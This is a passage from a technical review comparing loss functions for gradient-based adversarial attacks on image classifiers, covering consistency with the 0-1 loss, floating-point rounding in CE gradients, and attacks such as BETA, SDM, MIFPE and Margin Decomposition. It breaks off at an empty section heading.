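To look for the same effect in a real network, Xia and colleagues used PGD with CE to attack a VGG-16 convolutional network that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how much CE rose from the clean image to the final point. Successful attacks generally raised CE more than failed ones, but some failed attacks raised it as much as successful ones or more. In the ten failed attacks with the largest rises, the final probabilities were spread over many classes, and no wrong class stood out. The researchers call this a gradient trap. Unlike gradient masking, it leaves the attacker with usable gradients, but following them leads to a point where the prediction is unchanged.

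The gradient identity leads us to expect these scattered probabilities. But these comparisons are between different images, and the ten images may have had no adversarial example in the ball. In that case no loss could have succeeded, and the traps would not have affected the result.

Their larger experiment covers standard adversarial training and four variants of it (TRADES, BAT, IAAT and CAT). They attacked each model with 22 losses: CE, the margin loss and, for each of the ten classes, a targeted version of both, which pushes the image towards that class. They used each loss in five attacks, one computed on the model itself and four transferred from other models. In the pooled columns below, an image counts as broken if any of the attacks succeeds. All figures are robust accuracies for an L∞ ball of radius 0.024.

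| Training | CE on the model itself | CE, five attacks pooled | Best single attack of 110 | All 110 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.3% | 61.9% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| TRADES | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.1% | 56.4% |
| BAT | 61.7% | 61.6% | 60.7% | 55.8% |
| IAAT | 63.0% | 62.9% | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| CAT | 62.7% | 62.5% | 61.3% | 56.4% |

Xia and colleagues take the drop from 61.9% to 56.5% as proof that CE and the 0-1 loss have different maximisers in real networks. But the pooled attack also makes 110 attempts at each image, compared with five for the CE attack. With standard training, the best single attack improves on CE by only 1.4 points, and the remaining 4.4 points appear only after pooling.

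The margin loss, one of the 22, has maximiser consistency, so an attack that maximised it exactly would break every image that any of the 110 attacks broke. The actual margin attack failed to break at least 60.9% of images, so imperfect search alone made it miss adversarial examples for at least 4.4% of images. On the IAAT model, no single attack did better than CE, so switching to a consistent loss gained nothing. The experiment therefore shows large search failures more clearly than it shows inconsistency.

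Xia and colleagues also suggest that a suitable loss might remove the gap R − R' completely, and they recommend using several losses until someone proves that one does.

### Upper bounds and the BETA attack

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give such a proof and an argument for why CE became the default. In ordinary training, the 0-1 loss can be replaced with any differentiable function that never falls below it, because lowering this upper bound also limits the number of errors. CE divided by ln 2 is such a function, since CE is at least ln 2 at every error. Adversarial training adopted the same loss for the attacker, who maximises it. But the 0-1 loss can stay at zero even when its upper bound rises.

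Their example has two probability vectors. In the first, every class has a probability close to 1/K, and the true class is slightly ahead. In the second, the true class has slightly less than 1/2 and a single rival has slightly more. CE is close to ln K for the first and close to ln 2 for the second, which are the two ends of the band. An attacker who can reach both and maximises CE will therefore choose the first, and the attack will fail because the true class is still ahead.

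The argument shows that the usual justification for CE doesn't carry over to attacks, but it doesn't show that upper bounds on the 0-1 loss are bad attack losses. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 + margin), is also an upper bound, and it exceeds 1 exactly when the classifier is wrong. It therefore has threshold consistency. Because it ranks every error above every correct prediction, its maximiser is adversarial whenever an adversarial point exists.

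In learning theory, consistency is a property of losses used to train a classifier, and it differs from all three meanings above. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, study two-class problems in which the training loss is a function φ of the classifier's score, signed so that a positive score is correct. The logistic loss, which is CE for two classes, is consistent in ordinary training, meaning that minimising it also minimises the error rate. They show that no convex loss is consistent when the training loss is instead the worst value in each ball. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give the exact condition for consistency in this setting: the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) must fall below φ(0) for some score α. No convex loss meets this condition, but a margin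 loss clipped to lie between 0 and 1 does. The definitions are easy to get wrong, and Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Corrigendum to: Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, withdraw their earlier statement that calibration, a pointwise version of consistency, always implies it. CE is not consistent for adversarial training, but it has threshold consistency for an attack on a fixed two-class model.

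For the attacker, Robey and colleagues' Proposition 1 considers the largest rival margin m_i over all rival classes and all points in the ball. If this value is positive, the point that attains it is adversarial. Otherwise, the ball contains no adversarial example. This follows directly because a point is adversarial exactly when at least one m_i is positive there. The result holds for any classifier, whereas an earlier theorem by Gowal and colleagues covered only linear ones. It amounts to maximiser consistency for the margin loss.

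Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), takes the two maximisations in the opposite order. It searches separately for the point that maximises each rival class's margin, then returns the one with the largest margin. This avoids the kink in the margin loss where two rivals are tied. In one of their examples, the logits are (−b, −a, a) and the attacker starts from (0, −1), where the two rivals are tied, with an L2 budget of 0.8. CE rises fastest straight upwards and is maximised at (0, −0.2). The logits there are (0.2, 0, 0), so the prediction is still correct, with a CE of 0.970. BETA's search for one rival moves diagonally to logits of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), where the input is misclassified but the CE is lower, at 0.920.

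Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench, with 30 steps per class and RMSprop, a standard optimiser. They measured robust accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. On the strongest model, BETA gave 70.78% and AutoAttack 70.69%. BETA was about five times faster on average.

BETA still requires more computation than a single PGD run. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine incorrect classes, so running 30 steps per class takes 270 gradient computations. The same setting takes 2,970 with 100 classes and almost 30,000 with 1,000 classes.

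The results don't isolate the effect of consistency. If every search were exact, nine searches, each against one rival class, would find the same maximum as one search with the ordinary margin loss. BETA's gains over a single margin attack therefore come from searching better or more often. A targeted version of APGD, which also runs separately for each target class, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps.

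The comparison with ordinary PGD has a similar weakness. On a ResNet-18, a smaller network trained against ten-step PGD, robust accuracy was 45.91% under 40 steps of PGD and 43.64% under BETA with ten steps per class. But BETA needed 90 gradients per image, more than twice as many as PGD.

### A failed attack with a higher loss than a successful one

Comparing two attacks on the same image avoids the main weakness of the gradient-trap evidence, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full logits for two points within 8/255 of the same clean image, one found by PGD with CE and the other by the Carlini and Wagner attack. The last three rows below follow from the published logits.

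| | Failed point | Successful point |
|---|---|---|
| True-class logit | 1.438 | 2.864 |
| Strongest rival's logit | 1.036 | 3.367 |
| True-class probability | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Strongest rival's probability | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| CE | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| DLR | −0.358 | 0.135 |
| CE after doubling all logits | 0.616 | 1.320 |

Both CE values lie inside the band for ten classes. The most likely wrong class has 88% of the probability not assigned to the true class at the successful point, but only 29% at the failed point, where the other eight wrong classes share the rest. The margin and DLR losses rank the two points correctly.

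Doubling the logits changes no prediction but reverses the order of the CE values, so the misranking depends on how confident the model is. Scaling up the logits can correct the misranking, but it also shrinks the CE gradient wherever the classifier is already confident and correct.

Liu and colleagues call points like the failed one "high-loss non-adversarial examples". The pair proves that CE lacks threshold consistency on a real image. It doesn't prove that the exact maximiser of CE is correctly classified, because PGD may not have reached it. The ball could contain another adversarial point with a CE of 1.3, in which case a better search with CE would have succeeded.

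To see how common the problem is, they trained six networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and compared PGD with three other attacks: Carlini and Wagner's (C&W), Jitter, and FAB, which works with the decision boundary directly. They collected the images on which PGD failed and the other attack succeeded. For each image, they subtracted the CE at the other attack's successful point from the CE at PGD's failed point. The table gives the number of images and the average difference for the three networks they report in detail.

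| Network | C&W succeeds | FAB succeeds | Jitter succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 190 images, 0.105 | 213 images, 0.201 | 173 images, 0.107 |
| GoogLeNet | 192 images, 0.097 | 212 images, 0.182 | 180 images, 0.106 |
| VGG-19 | 202 images, 0.111 | 215 images, 0.202 | 192 images, 0.113 |

On average, PGD reached a higher CE than the attack that succeeded where it failed. This is strong evidence that PGD did not usually fail because its CE was too low. Liu and colleagues report that such failures occur at a rate of 1.5% to 3% across their settings, and the counts in the table correspond to about 1.7% to 2.2% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

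However, the counts include every image in the comparison, and the average difference can be positive even if the difference is negative on some images. On those images, PGD's search failed, because it reached a lower CE than a known adversarial point. The incidence therefore overestimates how often pairs are misranked in these comparisons, and it is an even weaker guide to how often the exact maximiser is correctly classified. PGD also breaks some images that the C&W attack misses.

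If inconsistency matters, CE should fall further behind when there are more classes, since the band is wider. The attack success rates that Liu and colleagues report for a ResNet-34 allow a rough check. Averaged over four kinds of adversarial training, PGD broke 49.3% of images on CIFAR-10 and the C&W attack broke 52.5%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 72.3% and 75.8%. C&W's advantage is about three points on both datasets, but relative to the number of images PGD left unbroken, it rises from about 6% on CIFAR-10 to 13% on CIFAR-100. This supports the consistency view only weakly, because the two attacks use different search procedures and the models differ in more than their number of classes.

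A consistent loss is of little use to an attacker whose search performs badly. With an L2 ball, the ranking reverses. On a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training, PGD broke 75.5% of images from Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, while the C&W attack broke 53.2%.

### How SDM combines CE with a consistent loss

Liu and colleagues respond to the problem with a new objective, the largest rival probability minus the true-class probability. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so it has threshold consistency, like the margin loss. They argue that maximising it directly tends to trap the search in local optima. Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), therefore approaches it in five stages:

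1. The first stage maximises minus the true-class probability.
2. The second stage starts from the result and raises the difference between the strongest rival and the true class.
3. The remaining stages divide this difference by the gap between the strongest rival's probability and the third-, fourth- or fifth-largest probability.

Until the attack succeeds, the difference is negative, so widening the gap also raises the loss. The later stages therefore lower the probability of one lower-ranked rival class after another, which counters the spread of probability that a CE attack can cause. The formula resembles DLR with probabilities in place of logits. SDM repeats the cycle of stages if the step budget allows, so 100 steps make two cycles of five ten-step stages.

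Because SDM uses sign steps, its first stage is the same as the CE attack. SDM's designers call the CE loss unreasonable, but they maximise it first because they found this useful for narrowing the search.

On the 190 ResNet-18 images where PGD had failed and the C&W attack had succeeded, SDM failed on only 20. Some of that improvement over PGD is due to selection, because the images were chosen so that PGD failed on all of them, and almost any different attack would look better. On the ResNet-34, SDM broke 54.3% of all CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over the four kinds of adversarial training. That is 5.0 points more than PGD, 4.2 more than APGD, and 1.8 more than the C&W attack, which already uses a consistent loss.

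## Ease of optimisation, first mechanism: gradients that shrink or are lost to rounding

A margin attack misses adversarial examples only because its search fails, and some of these failures are numerical. The gradient may be too small to move the search, or rounding may remove part of it and change its direction.

### Seven losses and one weighting constant

Carlini and Wagner ran into the problem of gradient size when they compared seven attack losses. Their attack has no fixed ball. It chooses a target class t and looks for the smallest change δ that makes the classifier predict t, by minimising

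D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ).

Here D is the distance from the clean image, f is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards predicting t, and the constant c sets the balance between the two.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to ensure this. Projected descent clips the pixels after every step, which can disturb optimisers that use momentum. Clipped descent puts the clipping inside the loss, but a pixel far past the limit then has a zero derivative and can get stuck. A change of variables writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w, so the pixel can't leave the range.

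For each of 1,000 instances, they tried 20 values of c by binary search and ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each value. The table gives their results on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, with randomly chosen target classes. Each cell shows the success rate and the average L2 distance of the successful attacks. The losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

| Loss to be minimised | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
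|---|---|---|---|
| CE for the target class | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 5.21 | 100%, 4.11 |
| 0.5 minus the target probability | 55%, 4.03 | 71%, 7.49 | 71%, 7.60 |
| Another logarithm of the target probability | 100%, 3.58 | 100%, 4.20 | 100%, 3.47 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44%, 3.22 | 63%, 8.99 | 74%, 15.06 |
| The same, smoothed | 44%, 3.47 | 63%, 9.55 | 74%, 15.84 |
| Margin between logits | 100%, 3.47 | 100%, 4.11 | 100%, 3.41 |
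| The same, smoothed | 100%, 3.53 | 100%, 4.14 | 100%, 3.43 |

The printed formula for the third loss takes the logarithm of a negative number, so it must contain a misprint. CE is the worst only in its distances, and only among the four losses that always succeeded, although Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of the seven. The short distances in the 44% cells are misleading because they leave out the harder images on which the attack failed.

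Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by the constant c, which weights the attack loss against distance. They found that the target logit rises almost in a straight line between a clean image and an adversarial example, so the target probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the clean image and steep near the adversarial example. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the start and 2⁻¹ at the end, roughly half a million times larger. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, when the loss outweighs distance and the attack overshoots. For the loss "0.5 minus the target probability", the average c was 10⁶. For the margin between logits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but at greater distances.

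This explanation fits the losses built directly on probabilities. Carlini and Wagner also apply it to CE, where it is less convincing. The derivative of −log p_t with respect to the target logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 when the target is still improbable. Targeted CE therefore has a large gradient at the clean image, and it succeeded on every instance.

The most informative comparison in the table is between CE and "0.5 minus the target probability". Both depend only on p_t and fall as it rises, so until p_t reaches 0.5 they rank all points identically and their gradients have the same direction. They are therefore equally consistent with the 0-1 loss in that range. Since CE still succeeded every time and the other loss on only 55% to 71% of instances, the difference must come from the size of the gradient.

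PGD inside a fixed ball has no distance term to balance against the loss. With sign steps, its updates also don't depend on the size of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic these two losses would give the same attack until p_t reached 0.5. A small gradient therefore harms such an attack only if the computer fails to represent it properly.

### The CE gradient in 32-bit arithmetic

Attacks typically compute the gradient of CE with respect to the logits using 32-bit numbers. This gradient is the vector of class probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart near 1 but far closer together near 0, so a rival class's probability of 10⁻⁹ can be stored, while a true-class probability of 1 − 10⁻⁹ rounds to exactly 1.

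The lead here means the true-class logit minus the largest other logit. The table shows the gradient for the logits (10, 0, −2) and (20, 0, −2), with the true class first.

| Lead | Arithmetic | True class | Strongest rival | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | exact | −5.154 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.540 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.14 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 32-bit | −5.150 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.540 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.14 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | exact | −2.340 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.061 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.79 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
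| 20 | 32-bit | 0 | 2.061 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.79 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At a lead of 10, rounding changes the true-class entry of the gradient by about 0.1%. At a lead of 20, rounding sets that entry to zero, while the other two stay nonzero. The attack's steps are then still chosen to raise the rival classes' scores, but no longer to lower the true class's score.

Losing the true-class entry can reverse the direction in which PGD moves a pixel. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the true logit at a rate of 3 and each of the two rival logits at a rate of 1. Brightening it helps the true class, so the attacker should darken it. The exact derivative of CE is −4.68 × 10⁻⁹, which would lead PGD to do so. Without the true-class entry, the computed derivative is +2.34 × 10⁻⁹, and PGD brightens the pixel instead.

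With one rival, the true-class entry rounds to zero at a lead of about 16.6, because exp(−16.6) is about half the gap between 1 and the next larger 32-bit number. With nine tied rivals, this threshold rises to about 18.8. At much larger leads, the rivals' probabilities also underflow (become too small to store), and the whole gradient is zero. The underflow thresholds in the last column below come from *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023). The middle column follows from the spacing of numbers near 1, assuming every operation uses the same format.

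| Format | Lead at which the true-class entry is lost | Lead at which the whole gradient is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 7.6 | 16.64 |
| 32-bit | about 16.6 | 103.28 |
| 64-bit | about 36.7 | 744.44 |

A sign step moves a pixel by the full step size even if its derivative is small. But if the derivative rounds to zero, the pixel doesn't move, and if it has the wrong sign, the pixel moves a full step in the wrong direction. An error of 0.1%, which occurs at a lead of 10, can flip the sign only for pixels where the effects of the different logits almost cancel out.

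### Defences that enlarge the logits

Very large leads occurred in networks trained with defensive distillation, a well-known defence. It divides the network's logits by a constant T, the temperature, during training but not when the network is in use. The network learns to compensate, so its logits end up about T times larger. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average sum of absolute logits of 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The defence had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

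Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, undid much of this by shrinking the inputs to the softmax. With two other minor changes, their attack succeeded on 96.4% of images. Their longer paper also tests L-BFGS, an older attack that had stopped because its gradients were zero. Either dividing the logits by T or replacing CE with the margin loss made it work again. Dividing by T did not fix the fast gradient sign method, so rounding was not the only obstacle for that attack. Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why it still failed.

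Croce and Hein showed the effect of scale on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which changes no prediction, and ran 100 steps of PGD with CE each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD found few adversarial examples. With smaller logits, it found many more. Rescaling can also change which point maximises CE, but that can't explain the failure at the original scale, where almost the whole gradient was zero.

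This weakness motivated DLR, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change DLR because the constant cancels out in both differences, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant doesn't change it because the factor cancels out in the ratio. Neither operation changes the classifier's decision either. For example, multiplying the logits (2, 1, −1) by 100 reduces CE from 0.349 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which a 32-bit softmax rounds to zero. DLR stays at −1/3, and its gradient with respect to the pixels doesn't change.

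The margin loss grows with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. But a constant factor doesn't affect sign steps unless it is so extreme that the numbers overflow or underflow. The margin loss also avoids the rounding problem of CE because it contains no exponentials. In Croce and Hein's comparisons, DLR still did much better on some models, beating the margin loss by up to 21 points, and it was never more than 5 points worse on any model. Softmax rounding can't explain the 21-point gap, because neither loss uses a softmax.

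### Rescaling the logits at every step

Yu and Xu keep CE but rescale the logits before each gradient computation. Let Δ be the difference between the largest and second-largest logits. Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimizing the impact of floating-point errors"), is

MIFPE = CE(T · z / Δ), with T ≈ 1,

where the attacker treats Δ as a fixed number when differentiating. After rescaling, the largest logit always leads the second by T, so neither kind of rounding loss can occur.

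They compared MIFPE with the other losses using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. They also plotted the distribution of Δ for three of the CIFAR-10 models. The percentages are robust accuracies.

| Model | Δ | CE | Margin | DLR | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | below 1 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% |
| TRADES | up to about 10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% |
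| Atzmon and colleagues | mostly above 103, up to thousands | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% |

Atzmon and colleagues' model classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly, so the CE attack broke only about 2 in 100 images, while MIFPE broke 41. MIFPE also strengthens the single-step fast gradient sign method, which leaves a robust accuracy of 79.83% with its original loss and 49.76% with MIFPE. (These two accuracies appear under a caption for TRADES, but they match Atzmon and colleagues' model.) The evidence for rounding is very strong here, since most leads are above the point at which the whole gradient vanishes.

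The other two rows don't fit this explanation. On the hypersphere model, Δ is below 1 and 32-bit arithmetic computes the CE gradient accurately, yet MIFPE improves on CE by 7.58 points, its second-largest gain on any model. If rounding were the cause, the gain should be close to zero.

Yu and Xu's own test also counts against rounding as the cause of CE's two-point deficit on the TRADES model. They attacked the model in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and PGD's results hardly changed. Moving from 32 to 64 bits makes relative rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, so it should have removed most of the deficit if rounding had caused it. Yu and Xu conclude only that higher precision is not a workable remedy. They also varied T and found that robust accuracy depended on it in a similar way in all three formats, apart from the value at which underflow set in, so T must affect the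 attack other than through rounding.

One such way is that rescaling changes the weights that CE gives to the rivals, even in exact arithmetic:

| Logits (true class first) | Loss | Weight on strongest rival | Weight on third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0, −2) | CE | 88% | 12% |
| (20, 0, −2) | MIFPE, T = 1 | 52% | 48% |
| (2.0, 1.9, 1.5) | CE | 60% | 40% |
| (2.0, 1.9, 1.5) | MIFPE, T = 1 | 98% | 2% |

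MIFPE's gradient spreads its weight over more rivals than CE's does when the lead is large, but puts almost all of it on the strongest rival when the lead is small, as the margin loss does. MIFPE therefore follows a different direction from CE, although Yu and Xu describe it as a faithful version of CE. This difference may also help MIFPE avoid correctly classified points where CE is high.

Yu and Xu also looked at images on which CE failed and MIFPE succeeded against the TRADES model. Within a few steps, the CE attack brought the true class's logit almost level with the highest other logit, then stalled, while MIFPE crossed the decision boundary. They attribute the stall to rounding errors that grow near the boundary. But when the two highest logits are almost equal, no probability is close to 1, so 32-bit arithmetic can compute the logit gradient accurately. The CE attack more likely stalled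 because it was moving in a poor direction.

### The 2025 analysis of relative errors

Yu and Xu had chosen T = 1 by experiment. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to derive the best value. They again identify underflow and rounding as the two sources of error, and analyse targeted and untargeted attacks separately, before and after the attack succeeds.

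For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the important part of the gradient is the one that raises the strongest rival relative to the true class. Write c = t/Δ for the factor that multiplies the logits, and p_1 for the true-class probability after rescaling. The coefficient of that part is

g = c · (1 − p_1).

If t is very large, p_1 approaches 1 and g shrinks towards zero. If t is very small, g also shrinks, because c does. Yu and colleagues assume a fixed maximum rounding error and divide it by the size of this part of the gradient, so the bound on the relative error is smallest where g is largest. Setting the derivative of g to zero gives

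t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S),

where B is the sum of exp(c(z_j − z_1)) over all classes, z_1 is the largest logit, and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z_1. Both B and S depend on t, so this is an equation to solve at every step rather than a direct formula.

With two classes, the equation reduces to t = 1 + exp(−t), whose solution is about 1.28. With nine tied rival classes, it becomes t = 1 + 9 · exp(−t), whose solution is about 2.10. Both are fairly close to the value of 1 that Yu and Xu had found by trial.

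The assumption of a fixed rounding error is questionable. In floating-point arithmetic, the error from rounding a number is normally proportional to the number, so multiplying the gradient by a larger c doesn't reduce its relative error. The value t* that minimises the bound may not minimise the actual error.

In this analysis, the recommended t once the attack has succeeded is the largest value that keeps the true class's probability from underflowing, with a minimum of 1. The resulting loss is called T-MIFPE.

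Yu and colleagues tested T-MIFPE with untargeted attacks on 30 combinations of model and perturbation ball, covering MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (a benchmark of larger photographs). It beat CE on every one, but usually improved on MIFPE by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. T-MIFPE and MIFPE gave identical robust accuracies on three of the 15 CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ ball, and T-MIFPE was slightly worse on both ImageNet models. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with the MMA method, robust accuracy was 47.05% under T-MIFPE and 39.76% under AutoAttack, so most of the failures on that model have some other cause.

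The comparison with the older losses has another weakness. The robust accuracies for CE, the margin loss and DLR match those in Yu and Xu's paper to two decimal places for every model listed in both papers, even though the papers describe different step-size schedules. This suggests that Yu and colleagues reused the older results. If they did, the schedule may account for part of the difference.

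### Models with small leads

Adversarially trained models often have leads of 10 or less, and the lead shrinks further as an attack makes progress. Rounding has little effect on CE in that range, but the losses still give different results.

Yu and Xu's comparison covers 19 CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ ball. MIFPE beat the margin loss on all of them, by between 0.01 and 2.24 points. The smallest gain was on Atzmon and colleagues' model, the one with the enormous logits, where rounding does the most damage to CE. This suggests that MIFPE's advantage over the margin loss does not come from better arithmetic. The margin loss avoids the softmax, so it has no such rounding errors for MIFPE to correct.

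On three of the 19 models, CE beat the margin loss, by 0.06, 0.51 and 0.97 points. Rounding hurts CE but not the margin loss, so it can't explain those results. The automatically found losses BS1 to BS5 are an even clearer case, because they beat the margin loss even though they are exposed to the same rounding errors as CE. All of them contain a softmax, and most contain several.

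## Ease of optimisation, second mechanism: gradients that lead the search to the wrong place

An attack can fail even if its loss is consistent with the 0-1 loss and its gradients are accurate. A gradient gives only the direction in which the loss rises from the current point. If the loss rises towards a correctly classified part of the ball and must fall before it rises towards an adversarial example, PGD moves towards the correctly classified part. This can happen even with the margin loss.

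### A slope that leads away from the only errors

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, illustrate the problem with a single input x and two classes. The clean input is x = 0, class 1 is the true class, and the attacker can move anywhere between −2 and 2. The following logits have the same shape as those in their example:

- z_2 = 0.5 − 0.5x
- z_1 = 2 − x if x is at least −0.5, and 3.25 + 1.5x otherwise

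| x | z_1 | z_2 | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 | wrong |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | −1.75 | right |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | right |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | right |

The classifier errs only to the left of −1.375. At the clean input, a step to the right lowers the rival's logit z_2 but lowers the true-class logit z_1 twice as fast. The margin therefore rises to the right, and PGD ends at x = 2, where the prediction is still correct. With only two classes, CE leads to the same point. An attack that only raised z_2 would go left and succeed.

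The margin's exact maximum is at x = −2, which is adversarial, so R − R' is zero and R' − R'' accounts for the whole failure. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one term of the loss outweighs the other and sends the attack in a poor direction.

### Measuring the imbalance

An image has thousands of pixel values, and the two terms can conflict at some and agree at others. Write z_max for the largest wrong-class logit. For pixel i, let a_i be the derivative of z_max and b_i the derivative of −z_y, so that the margin's derivative is a_i + b_i. The gradient imbalance ratio uses only the pixels where a_i and b_i have opposite signs:

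- r_1 is the sum of |a_i + b_i| over those pixels where a_i is larger in magnitude.
- r_2 is the same sum over those where b_i is larger in magnitude.

GIR = max(r_1 / r_2, r_2 / r_1)

Suppose an image has four pixels:

| Pixel | a | b | a + b | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | r_2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | r_2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | r_1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | neither |

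Here r_1 is 0.2 and r_2 is 1.0, so the ratio is 5. A sign step on the margin darkens pixel 1 and brightens the other three. A sign step on z_max alone darkens pixel 2 and brightens the other three. So dropping the true-class term changes the step only at pixels 1 and 2, which are the pixels that count towards r_2.

The ratio is a rough diagnostic. It weights pixels by the size of their derivatives, whereas a sign step moves them all equally far. It is also measured at only one point and can change as the attack moves. Ma and colleagues report a higher ratio for a defence called MART than for one called Sense, but PGD overestimates robust accuracy by at least 4.3 points on MART and at least 20.7 on Sense.

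### An inconsistent loss that beats the margin loss

The most important experiment in *Imbalanced Gradients* compares four attack losses: CE, the margin, z_max alone and −z_y alone. Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with each loss on all the CIFAR-10 test images, always with a step size of ε/4. On a network with standard adversarial training, each term alone was weaker than the full margin, as expected, since each leaves out half the relevant information. But on four other defences (Sense, FeaScatter, Bilateral and AdvInterp), raising z_max alone fooled the network on more images than raising the full margin. On these four, lowering z_y alone did about as well as CE, which suggests that this term dominates the CE gradient too.

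The advantage of z_max must come from the search, because with perfect searches the margin loss, which is consistent, would break at least as many images. z_max is not consistent. If the first class is the true one, z_max is 4 for the logits (5, 4, 0), where the prediction is right, and only 2 for (1, 2, 0), where it is wrong.

The paper's text gives success rates only for complete attacks, not for the separate terms. PGD with 40 steps made AdvInterp mislabel 27.52% of test images, FeaScatter 31.36%, Bilateral 39.05% and Sense 40.14%. These figures include images that the networks mislabel without an attack. The attack that Ma and colleagues built from the separate terms reached 54.93%, 57.84%, 60.61% and 60.09% on the same networks, in the same order.

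They also checked whether these defences have useless gradients. PGD beat the single-step attack on all four defences, and it succeeded on every image once they removed the limit on the perturbation. For 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, they sampled 100,000 random points in the allowed ball around each one and found no adversarial examples. The gradients were therefore informative, although they often pointed the wrong way.

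More restarts helped little. In the one-dimensional example, a random start to the left of −0.5 would lead to an error, so a few restarts would be enough. On 1,000 test images, however, 100 restarts of 400 steps still left AdvInterp with a robust accuracy of 70.70%. For many images, PGD must go wrong from most starting points in the ball.

### Margin Decomposition

Ma and colleagues' attack, Margin Decomposition (MD), works in two stages. In a run of 100 steps, the first 20 either raise z_max or lower z_y, switching between the two at each restart. The remaining 80 steps maximise the ordinary margin. Each run starts from a random point, and in each stage the step size begins near 2ε and shrinks to zero.

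They compared MD with four other attacks on 17 CIFAR-10 defences. It gave the lowest robust accuracy on all of them, but it beat the best of the other attacks by more than two points on only six:

| Defence | PGD with CE | PGD with margin | Best earlier attack | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvInterp | 73.05% | 73.12% | 50.85% | 45.07% |
| FeaScatter | 69.35% | 69.56% | 44.89% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 61.50% | 44.73% | 39.39% |
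| Sense | 60.61% | 60.68% | 46.32% | 39.91% |
| MMA | 47.96% | 48.10% | 46.39% | 43.82% |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 50.15% | 19.36% | 17.32% |

On the other 11 defences, MD's lead was between 0.54 and 1.96 points. On the first four defences in the table, the best earlier attack was Output Diversified Initialization, which gives the logits random weights for two steps and then maximises the margin. This attack closes most of the gap between PGD and MD, so a better starting point helps a lot on these models.

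PGD finds no more adversarial examples on the six defences with the margin loss than with CE, so neither CE's inconsistency nor softmax rounding can explain why PGD does so badly on them.

Part of the difference between PGD and MD probably comes from the step size. PGD used steps of 0.8/255, while MD starts with steps 20 times as large, and Ma and colleagues found that large initial steps clearly helped MD. APGD with DLR also starts with steps of 2ε, and it reduces AdvInterp's robust accuracy to 52.87%. The comparison between z_max and the full margin is stronger evidence because it used one step size for every loss.

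Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the loss while keeping the same search method, SPSA, which estimates gradients by evaluating the loss at nearby points, without backpropagation. They ran SPSA on 1,000 images with its usual loss and then with MD's two-stage losses. Its success rate rose from 24.80% to 40.30% on AdvInterp, from 28.20% to 45.60% on FeaScatter and from 37.90% to 48.80% on Sense.

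### Label smoothing as a cause

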